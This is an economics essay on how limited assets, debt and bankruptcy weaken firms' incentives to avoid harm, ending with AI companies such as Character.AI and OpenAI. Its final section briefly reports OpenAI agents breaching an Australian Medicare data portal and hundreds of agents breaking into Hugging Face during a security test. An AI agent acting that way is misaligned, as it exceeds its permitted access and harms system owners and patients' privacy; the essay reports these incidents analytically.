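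In the running example, the motive to spend on care is weak even when harm would follow at once. A manager who cuts care from $4.6 million to $1.6 million adds $3 million to this year's profit for certain, while the chance of an accident rises from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. So 98 out of 100 managers who make this cut never see an accident, and most of them will look better at their jobs than colleagues who kept spending. The motive is weaker still when the harm is 20 years away. A manager who has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, discounts at 5 per cent and ignores anything that happens after leaving gives that harm a weight of e^(−5), less than 1 per cent, and spends nothing on care.

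Trout cites a large body of sociological research finding that managers often resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profit. He points out that this resistance does not by itself show that the spending would have been worthwhile.

Downer's argument is weaker for companies with traded shares. A share price reflects investors' estimate of all the company's future profits, so a manager who owns shares, or who could lose the job if the price fell, has reason to care about losses that will arrive after retirement. This incentive depends on what investors can see, and they can see the $3 million in the next earnings report but not the rise in accident risk from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Even if they could see the risk, the share price would include only the losses that shareholders will bear, not the rest of the harm to victims. If the company has $50 million, or will probably have closed before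 the harm appears, investors with perfect foresight would still want their manager to spend $1.6 million.

Airlines provide some evidence of pressure from financial targets. The management scholar Peter Madsen found that an airline is most likely to have an accident when its results are close to its financial targets, and less likely the further it lands above or below them, according to Brigham Young University, where he teaches. One possible reason is that a small saving on maintenance matters most to an airline about to miss its target narrowly, since one far below would miss it anyway. If that is right, accidents will not simply become more common as profits fall, which makes it harder to find a link between financial trouble and safety.

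### Studies of distress and safety

The best-known attempt to find that link, Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), also concerns airlines. It compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986 with each carrier's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so the cost of an accident could not itself explain the low profit. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures at the accident rates of the early 1980s.

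This estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which is evidence against the idea that some managers are just good at both profit and safety. It was also stronger at small carriers, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3 per cent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at large carriers, but accidents are too rare to rule out the same effect at carriers of all sizes.

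Hazardous incidents that stop short of accidents are more common than accidents, and reports of them showed a clearer difference. Between 1981 and 1986, an extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small carriers but with more at large ones. These figures are hard to interpret because safety-conscious airlines may report more of what goes wrong.

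Rose could not tell why small, unprofitable airlines had more accidents. They may have been unable to borrow for maintenance, their owners may have had little left to lose, or a reputation for safety may have been worth less to them. Most of the people at risk were the airlines' own passengers, who can choose another airline if they suspect danger.

Filer and Golbe (2003), in *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, studied employee safety using inspection records from thirteen American industries between 1972 and 1987. Among firms with the lowest margins, those with higher margins had safer workplaces. Firms with more debt also had safer workplaces, but only when their margins were relatively low. The debt finding does not fit well with the view that owners with little of their own money at risk will neglect safety.

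This finding is also fragile. In their earlier working paper, which used 5,492 inspections of 793 plants, Golbe and Filer found that debt went with more serious violations, but the relationship reversed once they allowed for lasting differences between plants. They suggest that lenders may monitor indebted firms, or that such firms may try harder to avoid the cost of bankruptcy. However, violations of official standards measure danger only indirectly. An indebted firm may prefer machinery that lenders can inspect and seize, which would help it meet technical standards without making its workers safer. The data also included few firms close to collapse, since only about 3 per cent of the inspections were at plants whose parent company was making an operating loss.

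*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) studies firms that have broken a covenant, a condition in a loan contract that gives the lender more power over the borrower if the borrower breaks it. It concludes that creditors' interference and pressure to cut costs can worsen employees' working conditions. This need not contradict Filer and Golbe, because the owners of an indebted firm may spend more on safety to avoid a breach, and the lender may cut that spending after one.

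Pollution is closer to the external harm at issue here because it falls largely on strangers. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American firms had more spills when their cash flow was low that year or in earlier years. Future cash flow did not predict spills, though it probably would if some lasting weakness in a firm caused both its spills and its poor finances. In two natural experiments, where outside events changed how much money firms had, spills increased after firms lost resources and decreased after they gained them, compared with unaffected firms. This is stronger evidence than Rose's that money itself makes a difference. But extra money both pays for maintenance and gives the owners more to lose, so the result does not show which of the two prevents spills.

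*Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that held water pollution permits and went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, the rate at which they released pollutants beyond their permitted limits rose by 50 per cent. After they filed, it fell back to its level from well before bankruptcy. Any of several changes at filing could explain the fall. The firm can stop paying its old debts, which frees cash, and a court begins to supervise it. Since *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), American courts have also generally put damages for harm done during the proceedings ahead of old debts, so a polluter that was judgment-proof the week before may now have to pay. Every firm in the sample went bankrupt, so the results may not apply to firms that got into trouble and recovered.

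Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that oil and gas firms pollute more intensively as they become more distressed. They compare this to a risk-taking motive, since dirty methods save money now but may bring a large liability later. Failing firms may have reasons to gamble other than a shortage of cash or patience, and the study does not fully separate these motives.

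To help isolate the effect of liability, Akey and Appel studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the debts of their subsidiaries. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5.9 per cent, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. Changes in production did not seem to explain the rise. The size of the effect varied with the risk of insolvency and with how the company paid its executives. A shortage of cash is an unlikely explanation, since the decision changed what parents might owe but not their current earnings.

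## Why some operators prefer the riskier course

Some operators would choose the more dangerous of two courses even if the safer one cost no more. They may like risk. They may profit when things go well, while somebody else loses when things go badly. Or they may wrongly believe that the risk is tiny.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. An owner with a taste for risk would rather face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000 million than pay $1 million for certain, although the two cost the same on average. Liability for the full harm does not deter such an owner enough, so the law has to set damages above the harm or prescribe the level of care. Lopsided pay-offs call for a change in who bears the loss. Larger assets or a larger share of the loss do little to deter an owner who thinks the accident will not happen. That owner needs a better estimate of the danger, or a rule based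 on someone else's estimate. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, and a pure taste for risk is probably the least important of the three causes in large companies.

### Owners who keep the winnings

Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large company by putting in a tiny sum of their own and borrowing the rest. They answered that no lender would advance $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in $10,000, because the entrepreneur, with so little of their own money to lose, would pursue projects with enormous pay-offs and little chance of success. Economists call this behaviour risk-shifting.

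Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and owes $80 million. A safe course keeps the assets at $100 million, so the owners' shares are worth $20 million. A gamble turns the assets into $160 million or $20 million with equal chance, an average of $90 million. If it succeeds, the owners repay the loan and keep $80 million. If it fails, they get nothing and the lender takes the remaining $20 million. The owners' average is $40 million, twice what the safe course gives them, although the gamble reduces the average value of the assets by $10 million.

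Now suppose a failure also causes $500 million of harm to strangers, and the lender still collects first. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| | Safe course | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 20 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Lender | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Strangers | 0 | 0 | −500 | −250 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | −480 | −160 |

With the harm included, the gamble leaves society $260 million worse off than the safe course. It is still worth $20 million more to the owners, because failure would cost them everything even without the harm. They would choose the safe course only if the firm owed less than $40 million, whether or not the harm is counted.

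Jensen and Meckling explain the owners' preference by comparing shares with an option. Shareholders in an indebted firm have, in effect, a right to buy it back from its lenders for the amount of the debt, which they use only if the firm turns out to be worth more. A wider spread of outcomes makes this right more valuable, because the owners gain more when the firm does well and can leave it to the lenders when it does badly.

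A lender who expects the gamble will advance only $50 million, ignoring interest, in return for a promise of $80 million. The owners then have $50 million in cash and shares worth $40 million, or $90 million in total. They would have had $100 million if they could have made a believable promise to stay safe. They therefore have a reason to limit their own choices by accepting covenants or paying an auditor. Jensen and Meckling doubt that covenants can remove the problem entirely, because lenders would almost have to manage the firm themselves to do that.

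Strangers who might be harmed in an accident have no loan contract with the operator, so they can't discourage risk through interest rates or covenants as a lender can. A lender's precautions protect them only when the riskier course also endangers the loan. A lender whose collateral would survive the accident has little reason to object.

### Firms close to failure

Owners are more tempted to take the riskier course as their own money runs out. If the firm in the example owed $100 million, the safe course would leave its owners with nothing, while the gamble would give them $30 million on average. This expected behavior is usually called "gambling for resurrection."

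Many firms in financial distress do not take more risk. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, used outside changes in firms' debt burdens to isolate the effect of distress, and found that firms made less risky investments as they approached distress. The reduction was most common among firms with short-term debt, bank debt or tight covenants, which fits Jensen and Meckling's account of lenders protecting themselves. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* found similar behaviour among banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. Those in distress slowed their lending, cut dividends and issued shares.

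Other studies do find that firms in trouble gamble. *Do Firms Gamble for Resurrection from COVID-19?* (2024) reports that Chinese firms hit hard by the pandemic borrowed more and took more risk, especially those with moderate financial constraints and weak political connections. Chen and Duchin, who call the evidence mixed, found that distressed firms took extra risk through financial assets that passed for cash reserves. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, partly reconcile the conflicting findings. In their American and European data, firms with a medium amount of debt take less risk than firms with very little or very much, because they want to keep the option of borrowing safely later.

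These studies measure financial risk, which can move in the opposite direction from accident risk. A failing firm can reduce its bank's risk by selling speculative ventures while endangering its neighbours by skipping maintenance. Gilje's result is therefore compatible with Ohlrogge's finding that pollution rose before bankruptcy.

### Savings and loans in the 1980s

Depositors had little reason to protect themselves in the American savings-and-loan crisis, because the government had promised to repay them. Savings and loans, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they began paying more on deposits than their mortgages earned. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent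 at the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the thrifts' own insurance fund held only $6.3 billion.

The government let the thrifts keep operating. It lowered the capital they had to hold, relaxed their accounting rules and let them take on riskier business, such as lending to property developers. Under the new rules, a newcomer could build $1.3 billion of assets on $2 million of capital within a year, so a fall of 0.2 per cent in the value of the assets would more than wipe out the owners' investment. Depositors with up to $100,000 had no reason to care about the risk, and thrifts that offered high interest rates could attract as much money as they liked. The industry's assets grew by 56 per cent in three years.

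Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the eventual cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry the rest. Much of the early loss came from interest rates, before any thrifts had gambled. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, tried to separate these losses from those caused by gambling by estimating what the clean-up would have cost if every thrift had behaved like the mutuals, which belong to their depositors. Their estimate, in 1993 dollars, was slightly under $60 billion, compared with an actual $140 billion.

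Mutuals make a good comparison because they worked under the same regulations as thrifts with shareholders. A shareholder gains from a successful gamble, while a mutual's depositors mostly just receive their interest. A mutual's managers stand to lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if a gamble succeeds. Akerlof and Romer cite Benjamin Esty's finding that 26.8 per cent of stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 per cent of mutuals. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, found the same pattern among small thrifts between 2007 and 2013, when 11.5 per cent of stock thrifts failed, compared with 2.3 per cent of mutuals. A significant gap remained after allowing for local economic shocks and differences between the thrifts.

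A 1989 policy change offers a test of the remedy. Until then the insurer often rescued failed thrifts and kept them open, but its successor could only sell or close them. Sharma, in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, compared stock thrifts with mutuals, which have no shareholders, before and after the change. Relative to mutuals, stock thrifts shifted towards securities and away from loans on apartment buildings, although their construction lending rose modestly. She estimates that stock thrifts would have held $4.5 billion less in securities if rescues had still been available. The shift was small for an industry with more than $1,200 billion of assets, but it was in the direction that theory predicts when owners expect to lose their shares.

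### Looting

Akerlof and Romer argue that the owners of many thrifts were looting them, not gambling. Looting means that owners pay themselves more than the firm is worth and leave its creditors with the debts. A gambler wants the bet to succeed and so cares whether borrowers can repay, but some thrifts kept no proper loan records and did not have borrowers fill in applications.

In the model, owners loot a firm when they can take out more than it is truly worth. Suppose a thrift is worth $10 million and weak rules let its owners extract $15 million. They take the $15 million and let the thrift default. Because they plan to default, its future losses don't affect them, so they would accept a deal that added $1 million to today's payment and cost the thrift $50 million later. This can happen even without uncertainty. Unlike an owner who gambles in the hope of staying solvent, a looter does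 best when the firm goes bankrupt.

Accounting rules determined how much owners could take. In one of Akerlof and Romer's examples, a thrift owes depositors $3.8 billion and holds mortgages worth $3 billion. A second thrift takes it over for nothing and records the missing $800 million as "goodwill", an asset it can use to justify further dividends. Owners also took money through property loans. At Empire Savings and Loan in Texas, developers and thrift owners traded land among themselves at rising prices to justify larger loans. Empire eventually paid finder's fees for new "developers", who needed little more than a presentable financial statement.

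Akerlof and Romer added up the clean-up costs of the thrifts where investigators most strongly suspected fraud and reached $54 billion. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it includes losses from honest mistakes and older interest-rate problems and omits undetected looting. The FDIC blames high-risk development loans for most failures after 1982 and describes many of the new owners as merely greedy. The two accounts overlap, since an owner could make a bad development loan either to gamble or to loot.

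Looting also removes the motive for care, because owners who can empty the firm before an accident have nothing at stake. Larger assets on paper do not help, so the remedies are honest accounts, limits on payments to owners, and prosecution.

### Prizes for the winner and investors with many holdings

A firm without debt can face the same lopsided pay-off if most of the reward goes to whoever comes first. Suppose two firms compete for a $100 million market that goes to the better product, and the rival's product is certain to score 100. A safe design would score 90 and earn nothing. A risky design would score 120 or 40 with equal chance. It averages only 80, but it wins half the time, so it is worth $50 million on average. The rival's score has the same effect as the debt in the earlier example, because the firm loses no more by falling far short of it than by falling just short.

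A firm whose safe design scored 110 would not want to gamble, so prizes of this kind tempt the firms that are behind. One of economists' nicknames for gambling by failing thrifts is "fourth-quarter football", after the long passes that a losing team throws late in a game.

Liability can still deter an operator competing for a prize if the operator has enough to lose. If the risky design did $500 million of harm whenever it failed, an operator able to pay in full would face an expected bill of $250 million and reject the design. An operator with only $50 million would expect to lose $25 million and choose it. Here, liability outweighs the prize only when the operator has more than $100 million at risk. Trout sees a similar race for market share among AI developers.

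Investors who hold shares in many firms can also want more risk than the people who work in them. Suppose each of a hundred firms can choose between a certain $20 million and a 10 per cent chance of $300 million. An investor with an equal share in all of them prefers the gamble, which should produce about ten successes and $3,000 million in total, compared with $2,000 million from the certain option. An employee of any one firm would face a 90 per cent chance of losing their job if it took the gamble. Jensen and Meckling note that managers whose skills suit only one firm may avoid bankruptcy even when shareholders would accept the risk.

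If the riskier course harms no one outside the firm, the investor's preference for it is good for society, because spreading risk makes worthwhile ventures possible. The riskier course adds an average of $10 million in profit per firm, so the preference stops being good for society if the average harm to outsiders exceeds that amount. Investors with very broad portfolios may be a little more cautious, since a large accident could damage other companies in which they hold shares. A fund that owns only start-ups has less reason to worry about this.

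### Mistaken beliefs about rare disasters

An operator with all its money at risk can still take too little care because it underestimates the danger. Suppose the operator in the running example has $1,000 million, is strictly liable and believes that accidents are a tenth as likely as they are. It minimises x + 10·e^(−x), spends $2.3 million on care and runs a 1 per cent risk instead of 0.1 per cent. A well-informed operator with only $100 million would make the same choice. Doubling the mistaken operator's assets would not change its choice, because it already expects to pay for all the harm.

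People may also treat very small chances as zero. An operator that ignores any probability below one in 200 stops spending on safety at $3.0 million, the point at which it begins to ignore the accident, and leaves expected harm of $5 million. Experience corrects such errors slowly. The chance of 20 years without an accident is 82 per cent if the true risk is 1 per cent a year, and 98 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, though an operator may take it as proof.

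Competition to enter an activity can select for optimism even when the firms' estimates are right on average. Suppose an activity is worth $15 million after the cost of care, and the chance of a $1,000 million accident is 3 per cent. Expected harm is $30 million, so nobody should proceed. Five firms estimate the chance at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent. Four decline, but the firm with the lowest estimate expects only $10 million of harm and goes ahead. With more firms, it is more likely that at least one will badly underestimate the risk. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overvalued the prize. Trout includes this "winner's curse" among the biases of a young industry full of start-ups.

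Lopsided pay-offs also attract risk takers. The FDIC describes them moving into savings and loans once little capital was needed, among them dentists with no experience of running a financial institution. Regulators issued nearly 500 new charters between 1980 and 1986. Outsiders can't easily tell optimists from gamblers, but only the gamblers will take less risk if they have more to lose.

### Founders and employees with much to lose

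Many firms, however, are owned largely by people who have most of their wealth in them, and these owners may be much more cautious than the calculations suggest. In the example with debts of $80 million, suppose a founder has no other wealth and values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. The founder would then find the certain $20 million and the even chance of $80 million equally attractive, and a slightly more cautious founder would choose the safe course. Employees who would lose their jobs and the value of their shares have similar reasons for caution, and the low failure rate of mutuals suggests that managers with more to lose than to gain restrain risk.

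The thrift evidence is less favourable to concentrated owners. Until the 1980s a thrift with shareholders generally needed at least 400 of them, and none could hold more than 10 per cent. Akerlof and Romer think the end of these rules made abuse easier, because a single owner could direct the managers and arrange deals for private benefit. Single owners could also take out a great deal, often after investing very little. Managers at widely held thrifts were less involved in the abuse, since they wanted to keep their jobs and reputations.

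## Where the unpaid costs go

When the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's assets, bankruptcy law divides up what the operator still has. The rest of the loss stays with the victims or passes to insurers, taxpayers and other firms, most of whom never appear before the bankruptcy court.

### The order of payment

In the United States, a bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against the company, and its creditors must wait for a share of its assets. When Lovo, which generates voices with AI, filed in May 2026, a New York judge paused a suit by voice actors who accused it of training its system on their voices without proper permission. Lovo put its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Unless Lovo was insured, the actors could not collect more than that from it even if they won.

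When a company goes bankrupt, secured lenders collect first, from the assets the company pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including lawyers' fees and the cost of running the business in the meantime. Then come debts to which Congress has given priority, chiefly taxes and a limited amount of unpaid wages. Injured people share what remains with suppliers, bondholders and other ordinary creditors, in proportion to what each is owed, although Congress has given priority to the claims of people hurt by drunk drivers. In a liquidation, fines and punitive damages rank behind ordinary claims, and the owners come last.

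Suppose the operator in the running example, which has $50 million, causes $1,000 million of harm. It also owes $20 million to a secured lender, $20 million to suppliers and $1 million in wages and taxes, and the bankruptcy itself costs $3.5 million. The table shows how much each party gets, in millions of dollars.

| Claim | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lender | 20 | 20 |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | 3.5 | 3.5 |
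| Wages and taxes | 1 | 1 |
| Suppliers | 20 | 0.5 |
| People harmed by the accident | 1,000 | 25 |
| Owners | – | 0 |

Suppliers and victims together claim $1,020 million, but only $25.5 million is left, so they get 2.5 cents on the dollar. The victims are left with $975 million of uncompensated harm. Before the accident, the firm already owed $41 million, so the owners had only $9 million in it. That is too little to give them a reason to spend anything on care, unless the lender insisted on precautions or the owners had future profits to protect.

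Paying victims before every claim except the costs of the bankruptcy would help them little after a disaster of this size, since $50 million covers at most 5 per cent of the harm. If the harm were $40 million, victims would get $17 million under the present order but would recover everything under this one.

Some insolvent operators can pay victims more if they stay in business. The Californian electricity company PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims for wildfires that its equipment had started. Its customers would go on paying for power, so it could promise far more than a sale of its assets would have raised. PG&E settled the main fire claims for $25.5 billion, of which $13.5 billion went to a trust for victims. Half of the trust's money came as PG&E shares, so victims' compensation depended partly on the company's share price. By 2024 the trust was paying 70 per cent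 of each approved claim.

### Insurers, taxpayers and later owners

Another $11 billion of the PG&E settlement went to insurers and others who held insurers' claims. An insurer that pays for a burnt house or a hospital stay generally takes over the customer's right to claim against whoever caused the damage. In the running example, insurers that had covered $400 million of the harm would recover $10 million from the bankrupt operator. They would have to absorb the other $390 million or recover it through higher premiums, paid partly by people who live nowhere near the accident.

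Public budgets pay for emergency services, for the medical care of people on government health programmes and for much of the clean-up. Under the Superfund law, the US Environmental Protection Agency can clean up a contaminated site and bill those legally responsible, who can include the current owner of the land even if that owner did not cause the pollution. Someone who buys a plot without checking its history may therefore have to pay for cleaning up a bankrupt factory's pollution. Neighbours may also lose money if their houses fall in value.

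Sometimes the operator's insurer fails too. State guaranty funds then pay claims up to a limit, often $300,000, and charge the cost to the surviving insurers. Many states let those insurers recoup the money through higher premiums or lower taxes, so customers and taxpayers again pay part of the cost.

People whose injuries appear late can fare worst. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected from people who had breathed its fibres. The trust that took over those claims paid early claimants in full and soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid claimants at most a tenth of the value it assigned to their claims, including people who became ill only after the bankruptcy.

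### Caps, discharge and public relief

Governments also shift accident costs on purpose. Under an American law of 1851, a shipowner who did not know of the fault that caused an accident can limit most claims to the value of the ship afterwards, plus the payment due for the voyage. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore and killed six people. The ship's owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. That December, Congress agreed to pay the full cost of a new bridge, less whatever the government recovers from those responsible.

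A cap on damages weakens a rich operator's incentive to take care. If the law limited damages to $100 million in the running example, an operator with $1,000 million would take only as much care as one with $100 million, and an accident would be ten times as likely as without the cap. Requiring operators to hold more assets would not help, because assets above the cap are not at risk. Exceptions to the cap can restore the incentive. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, federal law capped damages from offshore rigs at $75 million, and the company also owed the full cost of removing the oil. The cap did not protect a company that had been grossly negligent or had broken safety regulations, and BP waived it.

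After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a public fund for the victims. The fund paid about $7 billion, and those who accepted its money gave up the right to sue the airlines. The victims got far more, and sooner, than they could have expected from litigation, but the public bore the cost. Congress has also limited liability for nuclear accidents, though it made reactor owners contribute to a shared pool.

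Bankruptcy shifts costs by cancelling debts. A company that reorganises generally owes nothing on its old debts beyond what its court-approved plan promises to pay. If a company sells everything instead, its debts are not cancelled, but the buyer can usually take the assets free of old claims, leaving victims with a claim on the sale price. The Supreme Court has set some limits. In 1986 it held that a trustee cannot abandon dangerous property in breach of laws that protect the public from an identified hazard. In 2024 it rejected a plan for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, that would have shielded the Sackler family from claimants who had not agreed to it. The family had owned the company but was not itself bankrupt.

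### Expecting a rescue

People who expect help after a disaster may prepare less for it, an effect economists call charity hazard. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) found that federal grants led American households to buy smaller flood policies but did not noticeably reduce the share of households with a policy.

Government aid that keeps an operator in business after an accident weakens its motive for care. Aid to victims does not have this effect if the operator would lose everything anyway, and neither does a rescue that wipes out the shareholders. The operator with $50 million in assets and future profits worth $200 million spends $3.2 million on care when it expects no rescue. If its owners think there is an even chance that the government would save the firm and let them keep it, they expect to lose only half of their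 $250 million stake in an accident. They then spend $2.5 million on care, and the chance of an accident doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

This is the usual objection to treating a company as "too big to fail", meaning that its collapse would do too much damage for the government to allow. The best evidence comes from banks, as with the thrifts that Sharma studied. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) examined German savings banks after a 2001 decision to remove their government guarantees, and found that the banks cut off their riskiest borrowers. Removing a guarantee may affect accident prevention differently, because a bank's lenders can also respond by demanding higher interest, whereas people who live near a hazardous plant have no comparable way of reacting.

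### Unplugged oil and gas wells

An oil or gas well needs a cement plug at the end of its life, or it can leak methane into the air and salty water into the ground. The owner has to pay for the plug after the well has stopped earning money. Large companies often sell declining fields to smaller ones, which can run old wells more cheaply but have less money for plugging them. If the last owner goes out of business and nobody else is liable, the well becomes an orphan and the government usually has to plug it.

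Raimi, Krupnick and colleagues (2021), in *Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells*, put the median cost at about $20,000 for plugging alone and $76,000 for plugging a well and restoring the land around it. A few wells cost more than $1 million.

American regulators require operators to post a bond, which the government can draw on if an operator does not plug its wells. The bonds have been far too small. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well. Its low estimate of the clean-up cost was $20,000 per well, and its high estimate was $145,000. The minimum bonds dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and an operator could cover all its federal wells in a state for $25,000, however many it had. A 2024 rule raised that minimum to $500,000, but the Interior Department ordered a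 review of the rule in February 2025.

In 2022 the US Geological Survey published a list of 117,672 unplugged orphaned wells. At median costs, plugging them would take about $2.4 billion, and plugging them and restoring the land would take about $9 billion. Congress had set aside $4.7 billion in 2021. The true cost is probably higher, because a few wells are very expensive and the list leaves out wells that the states have not yet documented.

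Venoco, a small Californian company, ran Platform Holly, off the coast near Santa Barbara, until another company's pipeline burst in 2015 and left Venoco with no way to get its oil to market. In 2017 it filed for bankruptcy and gave up its leases. The state, which held a $22 million bond, had to make the wells safe and agreed to pay Venoco about $1.1 million a month to use the onshore plant needed for the work. Fortunately for California, ExxonMobil, a rich company whose predecessor Mobil had once held the leases, agreed to plug the platform's 30 wells.

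The order of payment in a bankruptcy also affects who bears the unpaid costs. A US appeals court ruled in 1998 that plugging costs that fall due during a bankruptcy count as costs of the bankruptcy. This puts them ahead of ordinary creditors, but secured lenders still collect first from the assets pledged to them. Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2019, in the case of Redwater Energy. The company's trustee wanted to sell the good wells and walk away from the rest, but the court held that the proceeds had to go towards making the remaining wells safe before the lender could collect. Lenders in Canada therefore have more reason to ask how a borrower will pay for plugging.

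### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued the company over children who died by suicide or suffered psychological harm after using its chatbots. The children were users, so their injuries are not external harm, but bankruptcy law treats their claims like a stranger's.

Character.AI said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost it $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In Evans and Gilpatric's model,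 firms in this position, threatened more by poor profits than by liability, take the least care.

Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the firm Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models, and that Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two bids should bring in about $45 million in cash.

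Much of that may be spent before injured users receive any of it. If the company keeps losing $8 million to $9 million a month until the sales close, which it expects around 31 December, it will have lost $21 million to $24 million since filing. The costs of running the business during the bankruptcy are paid before older ordinary debts. Suppose $20 million is left for ordinary creditors with claims of $50 million. They would get 40 cents on the dollar, or 20 cents if injured users' claims added another $50 million. The real figures are unknown. Bot Mutiny noted in October that the company had not yet listed its assets and debts, and that it found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the lawsuits would be treated.

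*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell the assets free of claims as far as the law allows. People already injured could then claim against the sale proceeds but probably not against the buyer. The judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Users may also lose privacy. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Forty-two attorneys general objected, and California's said the company had promised not to sell users' data. Character.AI has since said that the buyer will get the accounts and data of adults but not of under-18s.

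Google, the richer partner in this case, hired Character.AI's two founders in August 2024 and licensed the company's technology, in a deal that press reports valued at about $2.7 billion. Much of the money went to existing shareholders, where later creditors could not easily reach it. The first of the families' lawsuits followed in October. The timing does not show that anyone arranged the deal to avoid liability.

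Google, Character.AI and the founders settled that suit and four others in January 2026, according to ABC 17 News. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contain no admission of liability. The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google paid most of the money or none. If Character.AI still owed some of it in October, the families may have to claim that part alongside its other creditors.

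The bankruptcy does not automatically stop a case against Character.AI's founders, whom the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names along with the company. People injured in future would have to seek compensation from the new owner. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and Hong reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's financial sponsor confidential. The News International has since named an investment fund, Octave Fund I, as the backer, but that does not show how much the new owner could pay if another child came to harm.

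## How far the argument fits AI companies

The people injured in the Character.AI cases were its own users, but in 2026 AI companies harmed strangers too. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in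 the attack.

This was external harm. The Australian government and Hugging Face presumably had to pay to investigate what had happened and secure their systems. If the agent saw any patients' health records, those patients lost some privacy too.

A shortage of money cannot explain either accident, because OpenAI could easily have paid for both. Two accidents do not prove that it took too little care, since some happen even when a company takes the efficient level of care. But by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), and in November California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack.

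### Assets and the $20 billion test

In December 2025 Trout asked whether each of the main AI developers could meet a sudden liability of $20 billion. That amount is roughly the most that one company can insure commercially, not an estimate of the harm AI might do. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. Using mid-2025 figures, he concluded that Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could pay, that smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it if their investors were willing to put in more money.

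Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. His paper recommends making developers insure against catastrophes, which could bring such companies business, although he notes that his employer did not fund the research. His conclusion that developers' limited assets are not the industry's main problem does not obviously serve that interest, and it surprised him because he had earlier argued the opposite. He now argues for compulsory insurance mostly on other grounds, such as competition.

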